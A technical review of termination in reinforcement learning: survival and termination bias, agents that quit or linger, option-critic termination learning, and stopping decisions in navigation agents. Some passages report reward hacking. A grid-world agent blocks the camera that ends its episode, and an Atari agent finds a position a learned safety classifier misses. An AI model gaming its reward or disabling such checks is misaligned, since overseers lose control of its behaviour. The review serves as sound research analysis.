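*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on simulated walking and reaching tasks and found a different ranking. On a scale where 1 is the expert's level, −log(1 − D) scored at least 0.91 on all six tasks. The neutral reward scored about 0 for the Ant, Hopper and Walker robots and 0.32 for a two-legged walker. Log(D) scored close to 0 for all four of these robots.

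Wang suggested that survival bias may be less widespread than people had thought. But in most of these tasks the only early ending is a fall, so a bias towards long episodes helps. The three formulas gave very different results only where the agent's behaviour could end the episode. In the two tasks with fixed-length episodes, HalfCheetah and Reacher, all three scored between 0.89 and 1.11. The neutral reward did well on the two-legged walker when Wang replaced the reinforcement learning method, so the training algorithm also mattered.

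Even implementations of the same algorithm can have opposite biases. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of tests in which an agent can either move back and forth until the time limit or end the episode. Every step earns +1 in one test and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first test and did worse than random in the second, because they prolonged every episode. A third ended its episodes and had the reverse results.

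The documentation of imitation, a software library for these methods, therefore recommends testing only in episodes of fixed length, and by default the software won't train GAIL on episodes of varying length. According to the documentation, an algorithm can solve some popular tasks by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative, and DAC lets all algorithms exploit the ending equally well but doesn't remove the problem. Fixed lengths make comparisons of imitation methods fairer, but tests that use them can't show whether an agent has learned to end its own episode.

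When a robot's episodes can end early only through success, designers can use negative rewards to encourage it to finish. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5, a vision-language-action model, with a reward learned from demonstrations. They warn that positive rewards can keep an agent from ever completing its task, and describe subtracting the largest possible reward from the reward at every step to make them all negative. This creates termination bias, a preference for ending episodes early, which the robot can satisfy only by succeeding. On a simulated threading task, their method raised the success rate from 14% to 92%, though they did not test how much the subtraction contributed.

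### Lingering under hand-written rewards

Designers who write the reward themselves run into the same problems. *Sight Over Site* (2025) describes a simulated inspection robot that had up to 100 steps to reach a place from which it could see its target. It received a small reward for facing the right way, which was meant to guide it. During training, the robot often collected this reward by turning back and forth on the spot until time ran out, even though a timeout brought the same penalty as a collision.

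Rewarding a manipulation robot at each step for its estimated level of progress can encourage it to stall near the goal. At a discount factor of 0.99, staying at 95% forever would be worth 95, far more than a final reward of 1. The −1 per step in Liang and colleagues' Robometer reward removes this incentive. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) argues that rewarding each increase in estimated progress also encourages stalling. That argument seems wrong as stated, because a step without a change in progress earns zero, and a robot stuck at 95% would still gain 0.05 by finishing.

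An agent may also linger by disabling whatever ends the episode. In a grid world from *MONA* (2025), an agent earns 1 for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block entering the hole. The agent obstructs the camera's view with one block and can then collect more than one reward. Ignoring discounting, a second reward increases the agent's total if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The agent's policy came from value iteration, which finds the best policy for a known environment, so imperfect learning cannot explain the result.

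Walking robots can linger by standing still. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), policies trained from scratch on stepping stones and balance beams tended to stop in front of the obstacle, because a fall would end the episode. The reward for matching the commanded speed was never enough to make them cross. A further bonus, given only when the robot's forward speed was close to the command, encouraged crossing.

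In the Atari game Road Runner, the player earns points while fleeing from a coyote. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) describe an agent that learned to kill itself at a precise moment so that it could repeat part of Level 1, where it earns more than on the harder Level 2. They credit the discovery to Bellemare and colleagues (2016). They call the behaviour a local optimum, because an agent has to practise Level 2 for a long time before it becomes worthwhile, and they say a human player would never get stuck in it.

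A network that had learned from a person which moves to block was meant to prevent the agent's deaths. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way to die. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote, presumably because the network did not classify that position as dangerous. Correcting mistakes in the training labels and retraining the network cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate them.

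### Robots that fall on purpose

Quitting is a familiar problem in training humanoid robots, where penalties for jerky or wasteful movement can outweigh the rewards an untrained robot earns. In *AGILE*, Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026) advise watching for a collapse in average episode length to nearly zero, a sign that the robot earns a better score by falling over than by continuing. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) reports a similar effect in a game, where a small, constant "fear" penalty made ending the game optimal even for an agent that could find the goal.

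A common way to discourage an agent from ending an episode early is to give it a constant reward for each step without a fall. *HuMBLE* (2026) includes this reward for that purpose and to keep the total reward positive. The reward suits walking, which has no natural end, but would encourage a robot to linger in a task it should complete.

The alternative is a penalty for falling. Zhao and colleagues explain that a fixed penalty works only if it is lower than the value of continuing in every state where the episode might end, and those values change during training. They instead set the value target for a fall to the target for a truncation minus 5, so falling is worse than continuing whether the other rewards are positive or negative. For a good ending, such as reaching a goal, they add 5 to that target. Over five training runs in which a humanoid learned to stand up, this method produced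 fewer bad endings and more consistent results than a hand-tuned penalty. However, it depends on the value estimates, and Zhao and colleagues warn that errors in them can feed back into training.

Some designers deliberately end an episode when the agent makes a mistake, so that it loses future reward. In *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the episode ends if the robot's foot on the board moves by more than 5 centimetres, so the robot must learn a firm stance before it can earn much reward for riding. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) found that a person's emergency stop can have the same effect on an agent if training treats it as a termination.

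### When quitting is the right decision

Given its reward, the robot with a 30% chance of success is right to stop. Whether the reward itself is wrong depends on what the penalty of 0.05 per step represents. If it reflects something each step really uses up, such as battery charge or a person's waiting time, and success is worth only twenty times as much as what one step uses, then the robot should stop. If the designers added the penalty only to make the robot hurry, they have unintentionally made abandoning hard tasks the better choice.

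The 30% success rate may also be wrong, or may rise with training. With practice the robot might succeed 80% of the time, and the attempt would then be worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A robot that quits at once never gets this practice. Quitting during training is therefore more likely to be a mistake than quitting by a well-trained robot that estimates its chances accurately.

Being able to quit later can also make an attempt worth starting. Suppose the first two steps reveal whether the attempt will succeed, and the robot incurs 0.10 in step penalties by taking them. In the 30% of cases where it will succeed, the robot continues, incurs another 0.40 and earns a reward of 1. Otherwise, it quits. Starting then has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.08, compared with −0.2 for committing to all ten steps.

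People want agents to give up early on impossible tasks, but few rewards encourage this. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains language-model agents to use software tools, includes unsolvable tasks but gives no positive reward for recognising them, so the paper does not claim that its agents learned from the reward when to give up. Adding such a reward could teach an agent to give up on every task. Suppose 40% of tasks are impossible, giving up on one of these earns 0.5, and completing a task earns 1. An agent that cannot tell which tasks are impossible, and succeeds on 30% of the others, would earn 0.20 on average by always giving up and 0.18 by always trying.

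## Learning when to end a sub-task

A robot fetching a cup has to walk down a corridor, enter the kitchen and grasp the cup, and it has to decide when each of these sub-tasks is over. After ending one, it chooses the next and keeps receiving rewards and penalties, so it can't escape penalties by ending a sub-task early, the way it could by ending the whole episode. Even so, agents that learn from reward when to end a sub-task tend to end every one after a single step.

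### Options

Researchers often describe sub-tasks as options, a framework that Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999. An option consists of:

- an initiation set, the states in which the agent may start the option
- a sub-policy, which chooses the agent's movements while the option is running
- a termination function, written β, which gives for each state the probability that the option ends there

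When an option ends, control returns to a policy over options, which picks the next one, possibly the same one. If β is 0.1 in every state, an option lasts ten steps on average; if it is 1, an option lasts one step, so the agent chooses an option at every step.

When a termination function ends a sub-task, training still counts the value of the next state, so this isn't a termination in the sense used so far.

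### How option-critic learns β

Designers can write β by hand, for example by ending a "go to the kitchen" option at the kitchen door. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, presented a method that learns β and the sub-policies together from the reward for the whole task. The designers only have to choose the number of options. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The current option's sub-policy picks a movement, and the agent observes the reward and the new state.
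2. The critic, the part of the system that estimates values, corrects its estimate for the current option.
3. The sub-policy shifts towards movements with high estimated values.
4. The termination function raises or lowers β for the new state.
5. The option ends with probability β. If it does, the policy over options picks again, usually taking the option with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one.

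The fourth step depends on two values. Q is the return the agent can expect from the new state if it continues with the current option, and V is the return it can expect if it chooses again. The expected return on arriving in the new state is therefore

U = (1 − β)·Q + β·V = Q − β·(Q − V)

The difference Q − V is the advantage of the current option. The update, called the termination gradient, raises β when the advantage is negative and lowers it when the advantage is positive, since these changes increase the expected return. This resembles the stopping rule for whole episodes, except that stopping is worth V, the value of choosing again, instead of a final reward.

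Bacon and colleagues tested the method in Four Rooms, a grid world of four rooms joined by doorways, where the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. After 1,000 episodes they moved the goal. Averaged over 350 runs, agents with options recovered faster than agents without them. The options were most likely to end near doorways, although the researchers hadn't specified doorways as good places to switch. In three of four Atari games, agents with eight options also outscored DQN, an earlier method without options.

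### Why options shrink to one step

Suppose a robot beside a doorway can either follow the corridor, with an estimated value of 0.80, or enter the room, with an estimated value of 0.70. If the robot always takes the best option when it chooses again, the value of choosing again, V, is 0.80. The corridor option then has an advantage of 0.80 − 0.80 = 0, and the room option has an advantage of 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10. Learning leaves β, the probability of ending an option, unchanged for the corridor option and raises it for the room option. This is sensible, since a robot on its way into the room should switch to the corridor.

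But no option can be worth more than the best one, so the advantage is never positive and β never falls. Value estimates fluctuate during training. If a few unlucky attempts lower the estimate for the corridor option to 0.69, its advantage becomes −0.01 and its β rises a little. When the estimate recovers to 0.80, the advantage returns to 0 but β stays where it is. Over thousands of updates, β gradually rises for every option until each lasts a single step.

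Making some choices at random weakens the effect slightly. If the robot takes the best option 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, V is 0.795. The corridor option then has an advantage of +0.005, so its β can fall. The room option has an advantage of −0.095, so the upward pressure on its β is 19 times stronger than the downward pressure on the corridor option's.

Bacon and colleagues noticed that their options became shorter and said this was to be expected, because an agent can in theory solve any task by choosing a new movement at every step. Maximising the return therefore gives the agent no reason to keep an option going. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, describes a second failure, in which the agent uses a single option for the whole of every episode. It lists a general remedy for both failures as an open problem.

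### A cost for switching

In their Atari experiments, Bacon and colleagues countered the shrinking by adding 0.01 to the advantage. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) justified such a correction in *When Waiting is not an Option*. They argued that choosing an option takes computation, whereas following one takes little, so an agent should incur a deliberation cost η whenever an option ends. In the termination gradient, Q − V becomes Q − V + η. β then rises only if choosing again is worth at least η more than continuing.

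The table reworks the doorway example. A positive number lowers β and a negative number raises it.

| Current option | No cost | η = 0.02 | η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, estimate 0.80 | 0 | +0.02 | +0.20 |
| Corridor, estimate briefly 0.69 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.19 |
| Room, estimate 0.70 | −0.10 | −0.08 | +0.10 |

When η is 0.02, the robot stays with the corridor option despite the noise but still abandons the room option. When η is 0.2, it learns to stay with the room option too, even though switching would bring it 0.10 more.

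Longer options also spread the penalty over more steps. If an option continues with probability p at each step, its average penalty per step is (1 − γp)·η. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that is η for a one-step option and about 0.11η for an option with p = 0.9.

In the Atari game Amidar, the player has to cover a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. Without a cost for switching options, Harb and colleagues' agent learned to end its options at every step. With the cost, options lasted for whole stretches of path and ended at certain intersections, where the agent had to choose a direction. The table gives the scores when the termination gradient counted only the immediate cost of a switch.

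| η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

When Harb and colleagues also counted the penalties for later switches, the scores were much more erratic. In Asterix, the agent scored 700 with η at 0.01 and 8,700 with η at 0.025. They reported one score per setting, so some of this difference may be chance. They also pointed out that the effect of η depends on its size relative to the values, so a game with larger rewards needs a larger η.

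Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, tested the deliberation cost, η, on simulated walking robots with two options each. In most environments, these robots learned faster and scored higher than robots without options, but the gain did not increase steadily with η. The gain was clearest for a Hopper that had to jump over slippery blocks or slide across them. Only the agent with options got past the blocks, using one option to hop on open ground and both to cross a block. In the standard walking tasks, the robot used one option to gain speed at the start of the episode and never returned to it. Klissarov and colleagues concluded that agents should learn η instead of relying on a designer to choose it.

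In *A Flexible Approach to Deliberation Cost in the Option-Critic Architecture*, Leal, Melchiades and Ramos (2025) set the deliberation cost η to 1/(1 + n), where n measures how long the agent has kept the same option, so η needs no tuning. They reported higher rewards than plain option-critic, including for a simulated four-legged robot. However, the formula doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. In Four Rooms, where no value exceeds 1, the starting cost of 1 is at least as large as anything the agent could gain by switching.

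### Ending where the outcome is predictable

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, stopped using reward to train β. They blamed the collapse partly on noise in the value estimates and found the deliberation cost too sensitive to η. In their method, reward still trains the sub-policies, but β learns to make the option's final state predictable. The measure is the entropy of that state:

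H = −Σ p(x)·log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the option ends in state x. An option that always ends in the same doorway has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that ends equally often in each of four states has an entropy of 2 bits.

To lower the entropy, the algorithm learns a model that predicts where an option will end from any given state. Broadly, it raises β in a state if the option ends there more often than in the states it would otherwise reach, and lowers β if the option ends there less often. Because β can move in both directions, it need not keep rising as it does in option-critic.

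Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this in a version of Four Rooms where the goal moved every 20 episodes. Their options mostly ended in small, distinct regions. With a deliberation cost, β tended to settle at 0 or 1 everywhere, so options either never ended or ended immediately, and the agents learned more slowly.

An option can end predictably without ending anywhere useful. One that always ends in a dead corner satisfies the objective as well as one that always ends in a doorway, although in practice the algorithm favoured states that the agent visited often. The algorithm also needs every option to end eventually, and Harutyunyan and colleagues had no general way to guarantee that.

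### Whether reward can teach β at all

In *When Do Options Help?* (September 2026), Liu and Jing argued that a termination function trained to maximise the return cannot help. In their analysis, the termination gradient drifts towards a rule of continuing only if the current option is worth more than V. If V is the value of the best option, and the agent uses the same estimates to choose options and to end them, this condition never holds. Every option then ends after one step, exactly as if β were fixed at 1.

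The two sets of estimates can differ when the agent explores. It may choose options by an optimistic score, which adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried, while β depends on the plain estimates. Liu and Jing proved that β can then block exploration permanently. In their example, a good option gives a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, and a bad option always gives 0.5. The agent first tries each option twice. With probability 1/16, the good option gives 0 both times, so its estimate is 0. From then on, even when the bonus favours the good option, β keeps the agent on the bad one because its estimate is higher, and the agent never gets the experience that would correct the error.

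Regret is the expected reward an agent misses by not always choosing the best option. In this example, the rule's regret after T steps is at least (T − 2)/64, while the regret of an agent with β fixed at 1 is at most 64 ln T + 2.1. After a million steps, the rule's regret is at least 15,600 and the fixed-β agent's is at most 890.

If the agent happens to be following the best option already, the block helps by keeping it from trying worse ones. Liu and Jing give an example where the rule does better than fixing β at 1. Their result does not contradict an older theorem by Sutton, Precup and Singh that leaving an option whenever switching is worth more improves the policy. That theorem assumes that the agent knows the true values, which an agent does not know while it is still learning.

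Liu and Jing then compared learned β with β fixed at 1 in five versions of Four Rooms that differed in the kind and amount of random movement. With two options, agents with learned β needed 12–24% fewer steps to reach the goal late in training. With four options, the two groups' step counts were within 5% of each other, and with eight, agents with learned β needed 11–37% more steps. In two versions with continuous positions and neural networks, neither approach was consistently better.

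In another variant, where every step subtracted 1 from the reward, Liu and Jing froze the trained agents and calculated their performance exactly. Going from one option to eight cut the expected number of steps from 962 to 117 with learned β, and from 963 to 122 with β fixed at 1. At every number of options, the difference between learned and fixed β was small enough to be due to chance.

More options helped even when each lasted only one step. Liu and Jing traced the benefit to a fault in the sub-policies, which settled on the first movement that looked good and then stopped learning. A typical option was stuck on a wrong movement in about three-fifths of states. Different options were stuck in different states, so the share of states in which every option was stuck fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. Exploration fixed the fault more directly. When sub-policies made random movements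 10% of the time in the second half of training, a single option needed 55 steps on average instead of 307.

"No room to help" somewhat overstates these results, since learned β helped in all five grid versions with two options. The proof also describes the values β moves toward, while in practice β spends much of training at intermediate values. But learned β becomes a handicap when the designer adds options, so its benefit is hard to rely on and can't explain why agents with more options do better.

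### A learned switching cost

In November 2026, Ammoura, Kayal and Daher proposed in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* that the agent should learn its deliberation cost. Maximising the return would drive this cost to zero, because the cost can only reduce the return, so they instead train a separate predictor to estimate what the agent would lose by switching options. The predictor's target is the value of the current option minus the value of the best alternative, or zero if the alternative is better.

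In the doorway example, the corridor option has a cost of 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, so its β falls. The room option has a cost of 0, so its β rises as before. If the estimate for the corridor option drops to 0.69 and the predictor catches up, that option's cost also drops to 0 and its β rises slightly, whereas a fixed η of 0.02 would have kept lowering β. The learned cost gives less protection against noise than the fixed one when two options are nearly equal. But unlike in plain option-critic, β comes down again once the estimate recovers.

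Ammoura and colleagues trained agents with four options in Four Rooms. The table gives averages over ten training runs and, for the number of steps, the standard deviation across runs. All agents always reached the goal.

| Method | Steps to goal | Steps per option |
|---|---|---|
| Plain option-critic | 26.6 ± 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Fixed cost, η = 0.005 | 33.0 ± 20.6 | 1.7 |
| Fixed cost, η = 0.01 | 30.2 ± 8.6 | 2.3 |
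| Leal and colleagues' cost | 68.7 ± 36.0 | 27.3 |
| Learned cost | 19.1 ± 4.9 | 3.0 |

The gap in results between the learned cost and plain option-critic is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is probably real, though ten runs is a small sample. The longest options gave the worst results, perhaps because the initial cost of 1 is large for this task.

In a second test, Pinball, the agent steers a ball around obstacles, and the ball's position and speed are continuous. Ammoura and colleagues moved the goal after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, agents with the learned cost succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for a fixed cost and 15% for Leal and colleagues' cost. Individual runs varied widely here too, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points for the fixed cost. Over all 250 episodes after the move, the success rates were 97% for the learned cost, 88% for the fixed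 cost and 89% for Leal and colleagues' cost.

The proofs from September don't rule out these gains, because they apply to a β that maximises the return alone, and Ammoura and colleagues subtract a switching cost from the return. Liu and Jing dismiss the deliberation cost and the termination critic as stopgaps, but leave open whether either can help, because both methods change the objective.

It is less clear that the gains came from better endings. Ammoura and colleagues did not test an agent with β fixed at 1, or one with more exploration in its sub-policies, so the learned cost may partly have compensated for the fault that Liu and Jing found. Plain option-critic is a fair substitute for the agent with β fixed at 1, since its options lasted only 1.5 steps, and the agent with the learned cost needed 28% fewer steps than it did. In Harb and colleagues' Atari experiments, agents without a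 cost ended their options at every step, and agents with a cost outscored them in 27 of 36 comparisons. Both results suggest that longer options can be useful if something other than the return makes them last.

The best length also depends on how well the agent can predict an option's outcome. *The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL* analyses agents that plan with an approximate model of their environment. The model's errors compound while an option runs, so the best β balances these errors against the effort of choosing again.

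### Endings set in advance or judged on the spot

Several recent systems avoid learning β. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026), the controller picks each option's length when the option starts, from 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 steps. In *OneDemo* (2026), a two-armed robot learns a task from a single demonstration. Its options follow a fixed order, and the policy predicts each one's duration at the start. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) uses options of one fixed length. For a simulated running robot, the best of three lengths was 5 steps for running backwards, 10 for walking backwards and 15 for walking forwards. Endings that depend on the state might therefore well improve on any fixed length.

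A robot that fixes a sub-task's duration in advance can't react when a grasp slips or takes longer than usual. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) compared three ways for a VLA to hand control back to the vision-language planner that gives it one instruction at a time: at fixed intervals, after a time the planner predicted, or when a success detector judged the instruction complete. The success detector gave consistently good results, and the predicted time gave the worst, probably because the VLA's execution time is hard to predict. On short tasks, which need little sequencing, the choice hardly mattered. However, the detector could read the simulator's hidden state, while a real robot would have to recognise the end of each step from its sensors. Some VLAs do this with an added output that ends one manipulation step and begins the next.

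## Stopping in the right place: navigation agents

A navigation agent that ends its episode too early cannot recover, even if it was following its route well, whereas a robot that ends a sub-task too early can usually choose another one. The navigation agent's mistakes are also easy to measure, because a simulator can compute its distance to the goal at every step.

In one common task, the agent follows written directions through a building it has never seen. In another, it gets only the name of an object, such as a television, and must find one. In both, it must take its stop action within a set distance of the goal, and this distance varies widely. R2R-CE, the building benchmark from the first section, allows 3 metres. *ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) allowed 1 metre for objects, which also had to be in view, and 0.2 metres when the agent knew the goal's coordinates.

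The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent stops within the allowed distance of the goal. The oracle success rate is the share in which it comes within that distance at any point, whether or not it stops there. The gap between the two rates seems like a natural measure of bad stopping, since it counts the episodes in which the agent reached the goal and still failed. An oracle stop is a different test, in which the simulator knows the goal and ends the episode when the agent reaches the right place. The agent keeps moving until then or until it runs out of time.

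### How AlphaNav decides to stop

AlphaNav (November 2026) is a fairly small model, with 2 billion parameters, that navigates using a single camera. For each decision, it receives the written directions, the current image and eight earlier images. It outputs a stop probability, a point in the image to head for, the probability that the route is in view, and the direction of the route relative to the robot's body. Fixed rules turn these outputs into movement. If the stop probability exceeds 0.9, the robot stops. Otherwise, it walks up to a metre towards a visible point on the route, or turns towards the predicted direction and looks again.

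The network computes the stop probability mainly from the part of the image where it predicts the route will continue. This makes sense when the agent is on course, since the goal lies at the end of the route. But if the agent has misread the directions, it presumably also bases the stop probability on the wrong part of the image.

The positive examples in training, which lie within 2 metres of the goal, get extra weight because they are rare. Karim and colleagues measured 4.64 negative labels for every positive one, so the weight w is 4.64. For a stop output p and a label s, which is 1 near the goal and 0 elsewhere, the loss is

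loss = −w·s·ln p − (1 − s)·ln(1 − p)

Suppose that, among situations that look the same to the network, a fraction q really are near the goal. The average loss is then smallest when

p/(1 − p) = w·q/(1 − q)

The weight therefore multiplies the odds of stopping by w. To undo this, the controller subtracts ln w (1.53) from the log odds, which divides the odds by w (4.64). A raw output of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, which the correction reduces to 1.94 to 1, or a probability of 0.66. This is below the threshold of 0.9, so the robot keeps going. It stops only when the raw output exceeds about 0.98. Applying the threshold to the raw output instead would lower the success rate from 53.3% to 52.1%.

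### Where the episodes end

Karim and colleagues trained the model three times with different random seeds and ran each version in 1,839 episodes in 11 buildings that were not in the training data. The table shows the average outcomes, with distances measured at the points where the agent made a decision.

| Outcome | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Stops within 3 m of the goal | 53.3% |
| Stops without having come within 3 m | 34.0% |
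| Comes within 3 m, moves on and stops elsewhere | 8.5% |
| Never stops | 4.2% |

In nearly three-quarters of the failures, the agent stops before it has come near its goal. Few of these stops are near misses. The agent stops more than 5 metres from the goal in 32.4% of all episodes, and these stops make up 69% of the failures.

Yet the stop output distinguishes good stopping places from bad ones fairly well. Its AUROC is 0.89, meaning there is an 89% chance that a randomly chosen decision within 2 metres of the goal gets a higher stop probability than a randomly chosen one farther away. The stop probability averages 0.54 within 2 metres and 0.07 beyond 5 metres.

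Stopping correctly is difficult because the agent makes most of its decisions far from the goal, and each one is a chance to stop in the wrong place. The three versions made 142,458 decisions, about 126,000 of them more than 3 metres from the goal. They stopped at roughly 2,350 of those distant decisions, or 1.9%, which was enough to end 42.5% of all episodes in the wrong place.

An agent can stop too far from its goal or keep moving when it is close enough to stop, and it helps to count these errors separately. AlphaNav made 44% of its stops outside the allowed distance, and it kept moving at about 82% of its decisions inside that distance. The 82% overstates the problem, because an agent 2.5 metres from its goal may sensibly walk closer before it stops. Only 8.9% of episodes came within 3 metres of the goal and still failed.

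The balance between the two errors can also shift when conditions change. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested agents with cracked or blurred cameras, poor lighting, drifting motion and broken motors, none of which the agents had met in training. The agents collided more often and became unable to end episodes successfully. For AlphaNav, an unfamiliar building alone may make the stop output unreliable. When the agent stopped, its corrected stop probability averaged 0.955, but only 45% of these stops were within the 2 metres that the output had learned to recognise. Subtracting ln w removes the bias that the weighting introduces, but it can't remove errors that arise because a kitchen in a new building looks like a hallway seen in training.

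Some false stops may also depend on how long the agent has been walking. For one version, the rate of stops more than 5 metres from the goal was 9 percentage points higher at decisions 9–11 than at the first three. The earlier images give the network a clue to elapsed time, because copies of the oldest image fill any empty places in the memory. In 300 test episodes without these images, the agent never stopped. That result is hard to interpret, because the network had always had eight images in training and may have failed on unfamiliar input. When Karim and colleagues trained an earlier, weaker version with shortened memories, its share of far stops rose from 44.5% to 49.3%, so elapsed time is probably not the whole explanation.

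### Why another threshold barely helps

A threshold of 0.9 requires high confidence, so Karim and colleagues tested whether lower values would work better. They replayed the recorded episodes and ended each one at the first decision above the new threshold. The replay is exact because the agent would have behaved identically up to that point. Success fell from 53.3% at a threshold of 0.9 to 52.3% at 0.7, 50.8% at 0.5 and 48.5% at 0.3.

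A lower threshold can only end an episode earlier, and a third of the episodes already end before the agent gets near its goal. Choosing the best threshold for each building in hindsight raises success only to 54.2%, and choosing the best one for each episode raises it to at most 61.5%.

The replays cannot show the effect of a threshold above 0.9 because the recordings end where the agent stopped. Success was still rising slightly at the top of the tested range, so a higher threshold might raise it a little more, but more episodes would then run to the time limit. In buildings from the training data, however, a threshold of 0.7 did slightly better than 0.9.

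Improving the stop output itself did not help either. In another experiment, Karim and colleagues used a loss that gives less weight to decisions the network already gets right, and let the agent control more of its own movement during training. These changes halved the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies, from 0.070 to 0.034, and raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.91. But success stayed about the same, going from 53.6% to 53.2%, as did the share of far stops, which went from 32.9% to 33.3%.

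Both quality measures cover all decisions, including the about 70% of AlphaNav's decisions that are so clear that the stop probability is below 1%. A network can therefore improve on average without correcting the few confident mistakes that end episodes. For a stop action, the error rate among actual stops is more informative than the accuracy over all decisions.

### What a perfect stop would add

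For one of the three versions, Karim and colleagues replaced the learned stop with an oracle stop that ended the episode within 1.5 metres of the goal. This change alone raised success from 53.6% to 72.5%. They also replaced the learned route with an oracle route, the shortest path to the goal. The table gives the success rate for each combination.

| Route followed | Agent decides when to stop | Simulator decides when to stop |
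|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| Shortest path to the goal | 84.6% | 99.7% |

Route errors therefore do more damage than stopping errors. The two also make each other worse. With the oracle route, the learned stop achieves 85% of the success of an oracle stop, but with the learned route it achieves only 74%. One likely reason is that an agent on the wrong route walks farther and so has more chances to stop by mistake.

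The gain of 18.9 points may overstate how often the agent was on course and merely stopped too soon, because with an oracle stop, a lost agent can wander for up to 500 actions and come across the goal by chance. Such chance finds added noticeably to the random agent's score in the room search by Wu and colleagues.

The oracle success rate has the opposite weakness, because it can understate what better stopping could achieve. It only re-scores the path the agent actually took, and a premature stop cuts that path short. If an agent stops in a corridor 8 metres before the kitchen, the episode looks like a failure of navigation, although the agent might have walked into the kitchen a few steps later. For this version of AlphaNav, the oracle success rate is 62.2%, which is 8.6 points above the actual success rate of 53.6%. The oracle stop reached 72.5%, a gain more than twice as large, even though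 it had to bring the agent within 1.5 metres instead of 3.

The gap between success and oracle success can grow while the agent gets better. With a threshold of 0.7 and a new memory image at every decision, AlphaNav's success rate was 49.3% and its oracle success rate was 53.7%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 and storing a new image only after half a metre of movement increased these to 53.6% and 62.2%, so the gap nearly doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 points. An agent that waits longer before stopping covers more ground and comes near more goals, but it walks past some of them.

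This makes it hard to compare systems by their gaps. Karim and colleagues list published results for 21 other systems and variants on the same benchmark, with gaps ranging from 5.0 to 13.3 points. The table shows a selection.

| System | Oracle success rate | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapNav | 53.0% | 39.7% | 13.3 |
| NaVid | 49.1% | 37.4% | 11.7 |
| AlphaNav | 62.2% | 53.3% | 8.9 |
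| NaVILA | 62.5% | 54.0% | 8.5 |
| JOP-VLN | 76.4% | 69.9% | 6.5 |
| Aux-Think | 60.0% | 54.8% | 5.2 |
| Efficient-VLN v2 | 78.2% | 73.2% | 5.0 |

The best systems tend to have small gaps, which suggests that they recognise their goals more reliably. But NaVILA and Aux-Think succeed almost equally often, although their gaps are 8.5 and 5.2. Aux-Think may be better at noticing that it has arrived, or it may stop early more often and so come near fewer goals. We would need an oracle-stop test of both systems to tell these explanations apart.

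### A stop action or a separate checker

Several older studies blamed poor stopping on policies that treat "stop" like any other action. *Learning to Stop* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2020) used a separate branch to decide at every step whether to stop. Its agent followed written directions through street-level panoramas of New York. If the agent continued, another branch chose a direction at intersections, and elsewhere the agent went straight on. The loss also gave extra weight to the stop signal.

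On the development set, this design completed 19.5% of tasks, compared with 15.3% for the same network with an ordinary stop action. On the test set, the figures were 16.7% and 14.1%. The weight seems to have mattered more than the separate branch. Without the extra weight to offset the scarcity of stop examples, the two-branch agent completed only 12.7% of tasks, compared with 15.4% for a single-branch version.

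Xiang and colleagues also ran oracle tests. Perfect directions raised task completion from 19.5% to 30.6%, and perfect stopping raised it to 61.0%. Stopping was therefore the larger problem for this agent, whereas AlphaNav loses more from routing errors. The tasks may explain the difference. On a street, the agent needs directions only at intersections, but it has to decide at every panorama whether to stop. For instance, it might have to tell which of two black fire hydrants is the right one, or stop slightly past a parking pay station instead of next to it.

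Wu and colleagues preferred a room classifier outside the policy to a stop action, but they gave no figures for the comparison, so the size of its advantage is unknown. The classifier was still a serious bottleneck. Their best agent lost about 60% of its successes when the classifier, instead of the simulator, decided whether it had arrived. Versions with a different planner or no planner lost a similar share.

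Song, Nguyen and Lee (2023), in *Learning to Terminate in Object Navigation*, combined both designs. They had noticed that agents searching for an object often ended the episode early to avoid further step penalties, which this report calls quitting. They kept the policy's stop action, called "Done", but added a second network, the judge, which could veto it. The judge was trained only on moments when the target was in view. In most of these the agent was still too far from the target to stop correctly, so the training loss gave more weight to hard cases.

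In testing, the agent stops at once if the policy's probability for "Done" and the judge's probability add up to at least 1.5. Otherwise, "Done" remains available with a probability equal to the judge's. Suppose the policy gives "Done" a probability of 0.95 and the judge gives 0.40. The sum is 1.35, so the agent does not stop automatically. It has a 60% chance of having to choose a movement, and its overall chance of stopping is 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%, compared with 95% without the judge.

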